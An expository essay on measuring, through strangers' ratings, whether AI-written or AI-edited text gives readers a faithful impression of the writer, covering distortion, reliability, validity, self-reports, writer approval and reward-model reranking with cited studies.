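# Using readers' ratings to measure whether AI text represents a person faithfully

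## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

People who write with the help of an AI model usually send the result under their own name, and readers form a view of how sure the sender is, what opinions she holds, and how much schooling she has had. The text represents her faithfully to the extent that readers form the same view from it as they would have from her own words. Researchers can measure the difference by asking strangers to rate both kinds of text and comparing the ratings. Most of the tools come from educational and psychological testing, a field that has long turned the judgements of fallible raters into scores.

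Ratings need to capture the kind of change shown in this invented example. A resident wants to comment on a council plan to close her street to through traffic. She gives an AI model bullet points saying that the walk to school would be safer, the corner shop might lose customers, and she has no idea what would happen to the bus. On her own, she would have written something like "I think I'm for it but I don't know about the bus." The model's paragraph includes the sentence "While bus routes deserve careful consideration, the benefits for children's safety are clear." She finds nothing to disagree with and sends it. Strangers who read it think she has a firm view and probably a degree, whereas strangers who read what she would have written herself think she leans in favour, is still making up her mind and left school early. A fact-checker would pass the model's version because she accepts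 every statement in it, but it reduces her doubt to a polite concession at the start of a sentence.

The resident is the *writer*, the person the text has to represent, even if the AI model composed every word. A *reader* is a third party, usually a paid stranger, who rates a text or the person behind it. The writer's *own text* is what she writes unaided. The *AI text* is what a model wrote or rewrote for her, including any edits she made before approving it, because a draft without those edits is one she might never have sent. An *attribute* is one quality that readers rate, such as the writer's confidence or her political stance, often on a scale from 0 to 100.

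*Distortion* is readers' rating of the writer from the AI text minus their rating of her from her own text. If readers rate the resident's confidence at 55 on average from her own paragraph and at 70 from the AI text, the distortion is 70 − 55 = +15 points. Each attribute has its own distortion, so a text can be accurate about a writer's stance but misleading about her education. Positive and negative distortions can cancel when a researcher averages over many people. If the AI text raises one writer's rating by 15 points and lowers another's by 15, the average distortion is zero, even though readers' impressions of both writers have changed.

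Under this definition, each reader gives an impression of one text, and the researcher compares the impressions afterwards. Readers never judge faithfulness themselves, because a stranger who has never met the resident could not do so. The definition also leaves out what the resident is really like. If she is surer of her opinion than her halting prose suggests, an AI text that makes her sound surer gives readers a more accurate impression of her but still counts as distorted. Before collecting any data, researchers therefore have to decide whether her own text is the right thing to compare with.

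### Why the writer cannot check for herself

The writer's approval is the easiest check to get, but it is unreliable because she reads the paragraph already knowing what she meant. People had this difficulty long before AI models wrote for them. Across the five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail, and the last two experiments traced this overconfidence to the difficulty of stepping outside one's own perspective. Someone who intends a line as sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm while rereading it, and so finds it hard to appreciate that the recipient may not. Similarly, the resident knows that the bus worries her, so she can find that worry in a concession that strangers skim past.

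Writers are also poor at guessing how strangers see them. In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of social network users in China, people guessed how others would judge their personality from their status updates. For four of five personality traits, the correlation between these guesses and the readers' average rating was between 0.28 and 0.30. For the fifth, openness, it was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Even a correlation of 0.30 means the guesses accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how people came across (0.30 squared is 0.09). These users had presumably written their updates themselves, and someone approving a paragraph in another voice has, if anything, less information to base a guess on.

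The most direct evidence on AI text comes from *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 81 people doing writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. For some tasks, the participants listed details, received an AI draft made from the list and edited it until it sounded like them. For others, they wrote alone. The researchers compared the texts using a style embedding, which turns each text into a string of numbers so that texts in a similar style are close together. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts stayed much closer to AI writing than to the same people's unaided writing. The participants did not seem to notice, since on a five-point scale they rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unaided ones.

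That gap has more than one possible explanation. The participants may have overlooked traces of the AI model's style, or the embedding may pick up features that ordinary people wouldn't count as part of a writer's voice. The comparison was also rough because people did different tasks with and without the AI model, and a eulogy will differ from an apology even when the same person writes both. Baumler and colleagues leave open how an audience would perceive the edited texts. A style embedding cannot settle that, because many small differences in wording may not change a reader's impression of the writer, while the removal of one "I don't know" may change it considerably.

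Another weakness of her approval as evidence is that the AI text may have changed her view. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) starts from emerging experimental evidence that writing with AI can change both the views people express and the opinions they hold afterwards. If the paragraph leaves the resident more certain about the road closure than she was when she typed her bullet points, her approval is sincere but tells a researcher little about whether the paragraph matched the view she started with.

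The raters are strangers because a friend of the resident would fill in her doubts from memory, whichever paragraph he read, while a stranger has only the text. If researchers assign texts to readers at random and don't tell them where the texts came from, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the texts. But strangers disagree with one another, and they can all be mistaken. Testing specialists treat these as separate problems.

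### Reliability and validity

Reliability concerns disagreement between ratings. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes it broadly as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. For ratings of texts, a replication means having the same texts rated again, by other readers or on another day, and checking whether the scores are the same.

Suppose five readers rate the resident's confidence from the AI text and answer 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100. Their mean is 70, and her own text scored 55, so the distortion is +15. Five other readers then answer the same question about the same paragraph with 35, 50, 55, 65 and 80. Their mean is 57, so the distortion is only +2. A researcher who had hired just one of these panels would report either a marked effect or almost none, depending on which panel it was.

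What both panels are trying to estimate is the text's *average impression*, the rating it would get on average from all readers of the intended kind. *Reliability* can then be put as a number between 0 and 1: the share of the variation in scores that would recur with other readers or on another occasion. Considering only the choice of readers, and assuming that each of them rates independently, it works out as

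reliability = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(readers) / n)

where V(texts) is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of average impressions across all the texts in the study, V(readers) is the variance of different readers' ratings of one text, and n is the number of readers per text. The first panel's five ratings have a variance of 500. If that is typical, and if average impressions vary across texts with a variance of 100, then five readers per text give 100 / (100 + 500/5) = 0.5. Half of the variation in the scores reflects the texts, and the other half reflects which five people happened to rate each one.

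AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards that the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other bodies, counts variation between qualified raters as error in this sense. The word "error" can mislead, because the reader who answered 40 and the reader who answered 100 may both have reported exactly what they thought. If the question is how a text strikes people, neither is wrong, and the difference between their answers is error only relative to the average impression.

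Validity concerns whether consistent scores measure what the researcher intended. Suppose that five readers of the AI text estimate how many years the resident spent in education, and answer 15, 16, 16, 16 and 17. The mean is 16, the spread is small, and a second panel would very likely give about the same answer. But she left school after 11 years, and adding a thousand more readers would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The textbook chapter *Overview of validity* explains that reliability does not show whether the consistent source of variation is the one the researcher hoped to measure.

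The validity of these ratings depends on how they are interpreted, so the same five numbers can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. They are off by five years as a measure of the resident's schooling, but they may be an excellent measure of how educated she seems to strangers, which is all a claim of distortion requires. However, the readers may have been rating the smoothness of the prose, even though the form asked about education. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after, and more agreement among readers cannot establish it.

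Readers do make shared mistakes of this kind. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles were written by a person or an AI model. In the three main experiments, people were right between 50 and 52% of the time, about what guessing would produce. They still agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Because accuracy was at chance, this weak agreement must have come from shared cues that did not work. For instance, participants were somewhat more likely to attribute a profile with grammatical mistakes to an AI model, although such profiles were more often human. Pooling more readers' judgments would have made the verdict on each profile more stable but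 not more accurate.

### How ratings become a signal for AI systems

Developers can use readers' ratings to describe existing texts and also to improve the texts that a model writes. A *reward model* is a model trained to predict human ratings. Developers give it texts with their ratings and adjust it until its predictions come close to those ratings. It can then score texts that no reader has seen, at very little cost. In the usual sequence, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers first train the reward model and then use it to improve the model that writes. With rejection sampling, the writing model produces many texts and developers train it further on those with the best scores. With reinforcement learning, they adjust it step by step so that high-scoring texts become more probable. *Reranking* leaves the writing model unchanged. The system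 generates several candidate texts for each request and keeps the one that the reward model scores best.

When reranking for faithfulness, the best candidate is the one whose predicted rating is closest to the rating readers would give the person's own text. Suppose readers would rate the resident's confidence at 55 from her own text, and the reward model predicts ratings of 72, 64 and 57 for three candidate paragraphs. Reranking for faithfulness keeps the third. A system that selected for high confidence would keep the first, which has the largest predicted distortion.

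Jakesch and colleagues also give an early example of selection by predicted judgement. They trained classifiers on their participants' guesses and used them to pick out AI-written profiles that were likely to look human. New participants judged the selected profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. The selection succeeded by picking text that fitted the readers' mistaken cues.

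*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies based on political opinion paragraphs written by adults in the UK. The studies cover the process from bullet points to reward models, and they are the running example for the methods that follow.

Each step relies on the one before. Researchers first choose a standard that the AI text ought to match, because they can't identify distortions without one. They then collect ratings and estimate how much of the variation is error, mainly using generalizability theory, which estimates several sources of error at once. Next they correct for readers' habits, such as rating everyone severely, and test whether the corrected ratings measure the qualities they are named after. It makes sense to consider optimising an AI system for those ratings only after these steps,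 because a reward model also learns the flaws in its ratings, and selection will favour texts that score higher because of those flaws.

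## Choosing what the AI text should be faithful to

Whether the resident's AI text is faithful depends on what a researcher compares it with. Compared with her own text, it overstates her confidence, scoring 70 where her text scores 55. But she rates her own confidence at 80, so the AI text is closer to her view of herself than her own writing is. The AI text also counts as faithful if the standard is her approval, since she read it and sent it, but not if the standard is similar wording, because almost none of her phrasing is left.

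Distortion takes the person's own text as the standard, which assumes that readers would otherwise have seen that text. That assumption is reasonable for someone who would have written to the council anyway and uses an AI model to save time. It is less reasonable for someone who would otherwise have stayed silent or asked her daughter to write the letter, because she wrote her own text only for the study.

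The writer's own text also has to be free of the AI model's influence. In two experiments with 2,582 people, autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes, according to PsyPost's news report *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Someone who has seen a model's draft may therefore write down the model's opinion as her own. The five studies in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by having writers finish their own paragraph on a political proposition before a model generated one.

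Under these assumptions, the person's own text provides a standard for every attribute, including those with no fact to check, such as how friendly the writer seems. The same kind of reader rates both texts on the same scale, so if strangers tend to give low ratings, that tendency lowers both ratings and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### When the own text and the self-report disagree

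A self-report is the writer's own rating of herself, such as the resident's 80 for confidence. Researchers can also use other outside facts about her, such as her years of schooling or her score in a quiz on the traffic plan. If R is the average rating that readers give from a text and S is the self-report, then

distortion = R(AI text) − R(own text)

accuracy error = R(text) − S

For the resident, whose distortion is +15, the accuracy error is 55 − 80 = −25 from her own text and 70 − 80 = −10 from the AI text. The AI text is therefore distorted by 15 points and still the more accurate of the two. The formulas fit together:

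accuracy error of AI text = accuracy error of own text + distortion

or, in her case, −10 = −25 + 15. A distortion makes readers more accurate when it runs in the opposite direction to the original error and is less than twice as large. For the resident, any distortion between 0 and +50 would do so. Now suppose a neighbour's two texts also get ratings of 55 and 70, but he puts his own confidence at 50. His distortion is +15 as well, yet his accuracy error grows from +5 to +20. Distortion alone cannot show whether readers ended up better or worse informed about a person.

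A company that makes a writing tool can use distortion to measure how its tool changed the way people come across. A councillor who wants to know how strongly residents feel cares more about accuracy error, and in the resident's case he is better off with the AI text. However, accuracy error is only meaningful if her 80 and the strangers' 55 are on the same scale. She may have answered 80 because she is surer about this than about most council business, while a stranger compares her paragraph with the others he has just read. Part of the −25 would then come from this difference in how they use the scale rather than from her prose. Distortion doesn't have this problem because strangers supply both ratings.

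### How accurately strangers judge people from text

If strangers learn almost nothing about a writer from her own text, an AI text can't reduce their accuracy by much. Psychologists have mostly studied what strangers learn from text using five broad personality traits, and they usually report the correlation between strangers' ratings and writers' self-ratings. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, illustrates these correlations with a hypothetical group in which half the people are high on a trait and half are low. A correlation of 0.30 means that judges place 65 out of every 100 people in the correct half, compared with 50 by guessing.

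Correlation and accuracy error measure different things. If an AI model made every writer seem 15 points more confident, readers could still rank the writers in the same order and the correlation would not change, but everyone's accuracy error would. The correlation falls when AI texts make writers harder to tell apart.

In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, 14 to 16 students read each person's last 20 status updates and rated that person's personality. A single reader's ratings had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.15 with the person's self-ratings, depending on the trait. Averaging the readers' ratings raised the correlations to between 0.17 and 0.27. The lowest, for conscientiousness, narrowly missed statistical significance. Even a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to fewer than 65 correct placements in 100.

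Tucaković, Bjekić and Knežević (2020), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Personality Judgments Based on Written Verbal Production*, obtained higher correlations: 0.44 for extraversion and 0.30 for conscientiousness. They asked 215 people with no background in psychology to judge five women, each from a text of around 200 words in which she had written down whatever came into her head. But the researchers had picked women whose self-ratings ranged from very low to very high, which made them easier to tell apart than five ordinary writers would be. With only five writers, misjudging one can also change the correlation a great deal, and the readers did misjudge a woman who had rated herself as more extraverted than average. They gave her a mean extraversion rating of 1.84 out of 5, the same as they gave the least extraverted of the five.

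Which traits readers can judge also depends on what people write about. In *Accuracy of Judgments of Personality Based on Textual Information* (Borkenau, Mosch and colleagues, 2016), 208 students wrote essays about their hobbies, friends, family, studies and plans, and 130 strangers read them. The strangers were most accurate about openness to experience, which had been one of the harder traits to judge from status updates, though their accuracy varied with the information they had. The study also measured accuracy differently, by comparing the strangers' impressions with descriptions by people who knew the students.

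The largest body of evidence comes from *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), which combined results on 44,178 people from 263 samples. The table gives the average correlation between people's self-ratings and one other person's ratings of them, grouped by how that person knew them.

| Trait | Strangers | Incidental acquaintances | Friends | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
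| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Openness | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Emotional stability | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Hiring more strangers helps only up to a point. Connelly and Ones estimated how strongly ratings would correlate with self-ratings if researchers could remove all the disagreement between raters and the instability of the self-ratings. For strangers, the correlations would still range from only 0.22 for emotional stability to 0.43 for extraversion, whereas for family members they would all be at least 0.80. Most of these strangers had seen or heard the person rather than read a text. The kind of information strangers had seems to make little difference to accuracy, as their correlations with self-ratings were similar across all kinds, but it does affect how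 much they agree with each other. For extraversion, two strangers' ratings correlated at 0.48 when they could watch and listen to someone in action but at 0.23 when they had only text or electronic messages, though the 0.23 comes from just four samples.

Readers may cause some of the shortfall, because a text can contain more information than they use. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* tested seven commercial AI models on people's streams of thought and video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. Human readers also differ in how accurately they judge writers. Across the six studies in *Individual Differences in Accurately Judging Personality From Text*, for example, people with higher empathic concern scores were more accurate. Accuracy error therefore depends on who reads the text, and replacing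 human readers with an AI model could reduce it without changing how the resident comes across to her neighbours.

With correlations as low as 0.15, a study could easily find no drop in accuracy after AI rewriting only because readers were already so inaccurate with the original text. Political stance should be easier to judge than personality, since a paragraph that argues for a road closure states the writer's position directly.

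### Why self-report needs other criteria beside it

So far the self-report has served as the truth, but there are good reasons not to rely on it alone. The psychologist David Funder argued that there is in principle a fact of the matter about what someone is like, and that researchers need several criteria to approximate it. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (Rau, Grosz and Back, 2025) explains that, in his view, researchers can check a judgment against the person's own view, other people's judgments and what the person later does. No single study can collect every criterion, but in Funder's words the goal "is always to gather as many criteria as you can".

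When a writer and her readers disagree about her, the readers may be right. Rau and colleagues identify two faults in the self-reports that most accuracy studies use. Short personality questionnaires ask abstract questions that people interpret differently, and many have an answer that sounds better than the others. If the resident rates herself at 80 because she thinks a good citizen ought to know her own mind, readers who put her at 55 may be closer to the truth. Connelly and Ones also found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

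Agreement between readers is easier to collect, but readers may agree on a wrong judgment because they share a stereotype. In the study by Tucaković and colleagues, the average extraversion ratings from 215 readers had a reliability of 0.99, even though they included ratings of the badly misjudged writer.

Behaviour is harder to fake, but researchers rarely use it because it is expensive to record. Rau and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a smartphone game in which players watch a short video of a stranger and guess how they answered particular questions. Some are trivia questions, so players are predicting the stranger's performance. A study of AI text could similarly give each writer a short quiz on the topic. If the resident gets three out of ten questions right, readers who think she is an expert after reading the AI text are mistaken, even if she also considers herself one.

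How far to trust a self-report depends on the attribute. The resident knows how many years she spent at school, and she knows better than anyone else how sure she feels, but she is a poor judge of whether she is friendly. Her opinion of herself isn't a relevant criterion for how clear her paragraph is.

Röttger and colleagues applied this second criterion to their own data by comparing readers' ratings with the writers' self-reports, and found that AI assistance made readers less accurate. The main text doesn't give the size of the drop, but its direction is informative because, by the arithmetic above, distortions can correct errors as well as add to them. The resident's case was therefore not typical, though AI text may still have brought readers' ratings of many individual writers closer to those writers' self-reports. The comparison also answers a possible objection to using writers'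 own texts as the standard, which is that AI models merely repair the damage that clumsy writing does to people's image. If that were the main effect, readers should have become more accurate.

### Whether the writer's approval is enough

A simpler proposal is to let the writer decide. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues (Study 1, with 1,501 writers), writers could edit the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. They then chose between it and their own paragraph for explaining that opinion to someone. They changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and mostly lightly. They preferred it in 2,835 of 4,503 cases (63.0%) and their own in 708 (15.7%), with no preference in the rest. Both paragraphs already existed, so writers probably didn't choose the AI one to save effort. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their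 opinion better than their own did.

If approval were the standard, nearly all these paragraphs would be faithful. But the writers approved texts with effects that they said they did not want. When the researchers asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how acceptable they would find various effects of AI, seeming clearer averaged 80.8 and seeming more informative 72.5, but seeming more extreme in their politics averaged only 35.0. The writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions or social background that readers saw in them. The AI paragraphs had all of these effects. For example, they made writers seem more extreme by a little over four points on average.

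Perhaps they didn't know that AI text could have such effects. Study 2 tested this explanation with 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up warning before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two. Depending on the group, the warning described effects that earlier writers had disliked (such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), effects they had liked, or both. A control group, which saw no warning, edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred 57.8% of them. None of the warnings changed either rate by a statistically significant amount.

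Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions is unlikely to explain the writers' preference. That is fair for general knowledge, but a warning about what AI "tends" to do leaves each writer to judge whether it has happened in her own paragraph, which writers do badly. A stronger test would show each writer the actual ratings, for example that strangers rated her confidence at 70 from the AI version and 55 from her own. If writers still chose the AI text, they would be knowingly accepting the trade-off.

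Writers may well approve of AI text even when they regret some of what it changed, because they are judging the whole paragraph. A writer may prefer a version that is much clearer but slightly less moderate, and still regret the lost moderation. A yes-or-no question records only the preference. The wording of the question matters too, because asking only about satisfaction can miss a loss of voice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to an AI model. Those who relied on it heavily rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people without access did, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

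Defenders of approval can reply that a person is entitled to appear better than her first draft. People ask friends to look over their letters, and nobody thinks an applicant misrepresents himself by correcting his spelling. The wish to appear better is common. The students in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* wanted readers to see them as more conscientious and more open than they rated themselves. Baumler and colleagues warn that a tool that points out leftover AI style could intrude on users' autonomy by prescribing what it means to "sound like" themselves. Of their 81 participants, 58 said they would want to work from an edited AI draft in future, even when personal style mattered.

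This reply is convincing for effects that the writer knows about and wants. A distortion is not a fault in itself, and a developer who tried to eliminate every distortion would be removing clarity that people had asked for. The reply doesn't cover effects the writer cannot see, since she can hardly have chosen them. It also doesn't settle the matter for readers, who gave no approval. A councillor who counts how many residents feel strongly will get the wrong total if an AI model has made half of their letters sound stronger, even if every resident is pleased with her letter. Writers' approval is therefore best treated as evidence about which distortions they mind, and used alongside a measurement of the distortions themselves.

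### Comparing the texts directly

Researchers can also compare the AI text with the person's own text by computer, without human judgments. This is cheap and gives the same result every time. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

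To measure change in meaning, they used sentence embeddings, which work like style embeddings but place texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. The shifts were still large when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only grammar. Word frequencies and grammar showed a similar contrast. Even when making minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, including many uses of "I".

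Before one of the grammar edits, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the text to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and it removed "perhaps". The first change reverses a claim, and the second could make the student seem more certain. Both changes appear as distance between embeddings, which does not distinguish one from the other.

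Measures of style do not even closely track writers' own judgments. Baumler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between their style embedding and participants' ratings of how well each text captured their own style. The two measures share about 6% of their variation (0.24 squared), so one is a poor substitute for the other. The embedding did capture some individual style, since editing moved the drafts closer to each participant's own style than to other people's. But the edited texts still resembled one another more than they resembled their editors' unaided writing.

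Measures of the text and measures of impressions can seem to contradict each other. Abdulhai and colleagues used an AI model to classify the essays on money and happiness, and found that the share taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without access. In Röttger and colleagues' study of political writing, readers found writers more extreme when they had used AI. The different tasks may explain some of this. The models in the political study had the writer's rating, bullet points or paragraph to argue from, whereas the essay writers could ask a model to answer an open question. Heavy users may also have been more neutral to begin with. Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the AI model at random, but people chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have had the most reason to let it write. The political study does not have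 this weakness because it compares two texts by the same person.

Comparing the texts still reveals a kind of unfaithfulness that may not show up in ratings of the writer. Suppose the AI text drops the resident's concern for the corner shop and has her worry about parking instead. Strangers might give her the same ratings for stance, confidence and education, so the distortion on every attribute would be zero, even though she never mentioned parking. A study that relies on readers' impressions therefore needs a separate check that the AI text keeps the writer's claims. The writer could do this herself, or a second group of readers could compare the two texts.

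### Systems that answer for a person

Some AI systems go further than drafting and answer questions in a person's place, for example by predicting how she would respond to a survey. There may then be no own text to compare with, but there is a natural standard in her own answers. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, the researcher should ask her the same questions again some weeks later and use her consistency as the benchmark:

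relative agreement = (share of her first answers that the system matches) / (share of her first answers that she matches herself)

If the system matches 60 of the resident's 100 answers and she repeats 80 of them in a second round, relative agreement is 60/80 = 0.75. Using only the first round would suggest that the system made 40 errors, but the resident herself answered differently 20 times in the second. Personality researchers also correct for the instability of ratings over time. When Connelly and Ones did this, the average correlation between friends' ratings and self-ratings of extraversion rose from 0.40 to 0.51.

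The ratio can be high even for a system that knows nothing about the person. Suppose that giving the most common answer to every question would match 55 of the resident's answers. The system's 60 matches are only 5 more than that, while her own consistency of 80 is 25 more, so the system has closed 20% of the gap. Her repeated answers are also a fair benchmark only if she has not changed her mind between the two rounds. If the council publishes a new bus timetable in that time, some of her inconsistency is a reasonable response to the news, and counting it makes the benchmark too easy.

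The same reasoning applies to the texts people write themselves. If the resident wrote about the road closure on two separate days, strangers might rate her confidence at 55 from one paragraph and at 63 from the other, with no AI model involved. Röttger and colleagues collected one such paragraph per writer on each proposition. That is enough for an average over thousands of paragraphs, because chance variation cancels out, but not to show that an AI text misrepresented one particular writer by eight points. It is also not enough for averaging the sizes of distortions while ignoring their signs, since that average counts each writer's ordinary variation as if the AI model had caused it.

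## Collecting the ratings

Researchers who use the writer's own text as the standard need pairs of texts, readers, questions to ask them, and a way to estimate distortion from their answers. Röttger and colleagues made these choices for Study 1, which they ran in June and July 2025. Other studies chose differently at almost every step.

### Producing the pairs of texts

The 1,501 writers were UK adults from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and as a group they matched the census on age, gender and race. Each writer responded to three political propositions, which the researchers drew at random from a pool of 100. One proposition in the pool was that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccination for all eligible citizens. The writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

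An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs. It was told to write 100 to 150 words if it had only the rating or the bullet points, and to "rewrite" or "improve" the text without changing its length if it had the full paragraph. Each writer worked with three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o) and all three kinds of input, in random combinations. Finally, the writer edited the AI paragraph.

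A simpler design would give an AI model to half the writers and compare the two halves. This is closer to ordinary life, since hardly anyone writes the same text twice, but the halves would also differ by chance. Suppose average impressions of confidence vary between writers with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 writers in each half, the difference between the halves has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 20 × √(2/100) ≈ 2.8 points. If instead 100 writers each supply both texts, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to 2 points with half as many people. Only the paired design also shows how the effect varies from writer to writer.

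The drawback of pairing is that the writer reads the AI paragraph just after working out her own argument. She may notice changes that a hurried user would miss, in which case the approved texts are more faithful than usual. But she may also check a paragraph for a study less carefully than a letter to her employer, because little depends on it.

Drawing the propositions at random also has a drawback, because some people have to write about things they don't care about. Letting them choose would fill the study with favourite topics and strong opinions. Röttger and colleagues asked writers how well they knew each issue, how important it was to them and how confident they were in their view. The median answers were 56, 65 and 74 out of 100, and the main results held when the researchers dropped cases with answers below 50.

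The main analysis leaves out the 708 AI paragraphs that the writer liked less than her own, since she would presumably send her own text instead. This suits a study of what reaches the public. A developer who wants to know what a model does to people's writing should keep the rejected texts, because writers may have rejected the most distorted ones. In Study 1, the results were robust to including the rejected texts and to ignoring the writers' edits.

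### Choosing the readers

The finished pool of 10,008 paragraphs contained the writer's own text and an AI text for each of the 4,503 cases, plus the unedited versions of about 1,000 AI texts. Each of 10,017 readers rated ten paragraphs, so each paragraph had about ten readers. Whether ten are enough depends on how much readers disagree, which a later section covers. No writer was also a reader. If paragraphs were assigned purely at random, fewer than one reader in 100 would have seen two versions of the same text.

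The readers were also UK adults from Prolific, but because the sample was so large, the researchers did not try to match it to the census. A large sample can still be unrepresentative. If people who take paid surveys are unusually quick to take fluent prose as a sign of education, recruiting more of them will not remove that bias. Random assignment still makes the comparison between people's own texts and AI texts fair for readers of this kind.

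The right readers are the people who would see the text in real life, or the nearest available substitute. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, recruited people who used LinkedIn at least once a month. For the resident's comment on the road closure, the ideal readers would be councillors and neighbours, but they are much harder to recruit in the thousands.

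AI models would be cheaper than either, but their ratings can differ from people's. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise paragraphs from computer science papers. Some revisions only polished the text, while others also addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. Two other AI models, acting as reviewers, rated the second kind clearer, but four PhD students who read revisions by GPT-6 Astra found that kind harder to read.

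### What readers know about the source

Study 1's readers did not know who had written the paragraphs, and their instructions did not mention AI. But a councillor may learn or guess that a letter came from an AI model, and then he reacts to that as well as to the words.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this second reaction with 261 readers in Japan. Each reader rated the supposed author of each of four texts, such as a campaign speech or a letter of thanks. After each rating, the researchers told the reader what percentage of the text an AI model had supposedly generated or edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked the same questions again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, so the researchers could set the percentage anywhere from 0 to 100 without changing the words.

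The higher the percentage, the more readers lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. With personal messages, likability fell most, dropping 3.8 points further than with descriptive texts such as encyclopedia entries, on a scale that adds up seven seven-point items. Perceived competence fell less with persuasive texts, which are closer to Study 1's paragraphs, than with descriptive ones. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Some of the fall may come from the procedure, because people who answer a question, hear about AI and then answer the question again can guess what the researchers expect. Using separate groups of readers, one of them told about the AI from the start, would avoid this.

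If readers of the AI text know its source, the total change in how they see the writer has two parts:

total change = [R(AI text, source hidden) − R(own text, source hidden)] + [R(AI text, source known) − R(AI text, source hidden)]

Blind ratings measure only the first bracket, the blind distortion. Suppose readers rate the resident's competence at 50 from her own text, 65 from the AI text, and 57 from the AI text once they know where it came from. The blind distortion is +15, but disclosure lowers the rating by 8, so the total change is +7. The literature review in *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment with the same pattern, in which people rated AI-generated advertisements above human ones and disclosure reduced the advantage.

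Readers guess at a text's source even when it is hidden. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) ran three experiments in which 940 people in the US judged press releases by fictional freelancers. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers made half sound more like AI with wordier sentences and rarer synonyms, and told participants that the freelancers might have used generative AI. In the third experiment, readers who least suspected a freelancer of using AI rated their likelihood of hiring him at about 75 out of 100, while those who most suspected it rated theirs at about 40. In the first experiment, readers thought an AI model had written the text in 42.2% of cases when the freelancer appeared to be a man and 35.3% when the freelancer appeared to be a woman.

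Some of the gap in hiring may arise because readers who already disliked a press release concluded that an AI model had written it. Even so, blind ratings reflect any suspicion the text itself raises. To measure that suspicion without prompting it, researchers can ask about AI only after readers have given all their other ratings. Joos and colleagues did this, and their readers identified the source correctly 49% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. When unsure, readers tended to assume that a person had written the post.

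### Rating one text or comparing two

Study 1's readers rated paragraphs one at a time, but they could have seen both versions side by side and said which writer seemed more confident. Comparing has the advantage that a reader's habits, such as avoiding high scores, affect both texts equally. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some people gave the lowest or highest score on a five-point scale 10% of the time and others 81%. People's rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them.

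Single ratings fit the definition of distortion better than side-by-side comparisons. The councillor sees only one version of the resident's comment, whereas a reader who sees both will notice that "I don't know" is missing from the second, and most would also work out what the study was about. Unlike side-by-side comparisons, single ratings also give the size of the difference in points and can be compared with the writer's rating of herself.

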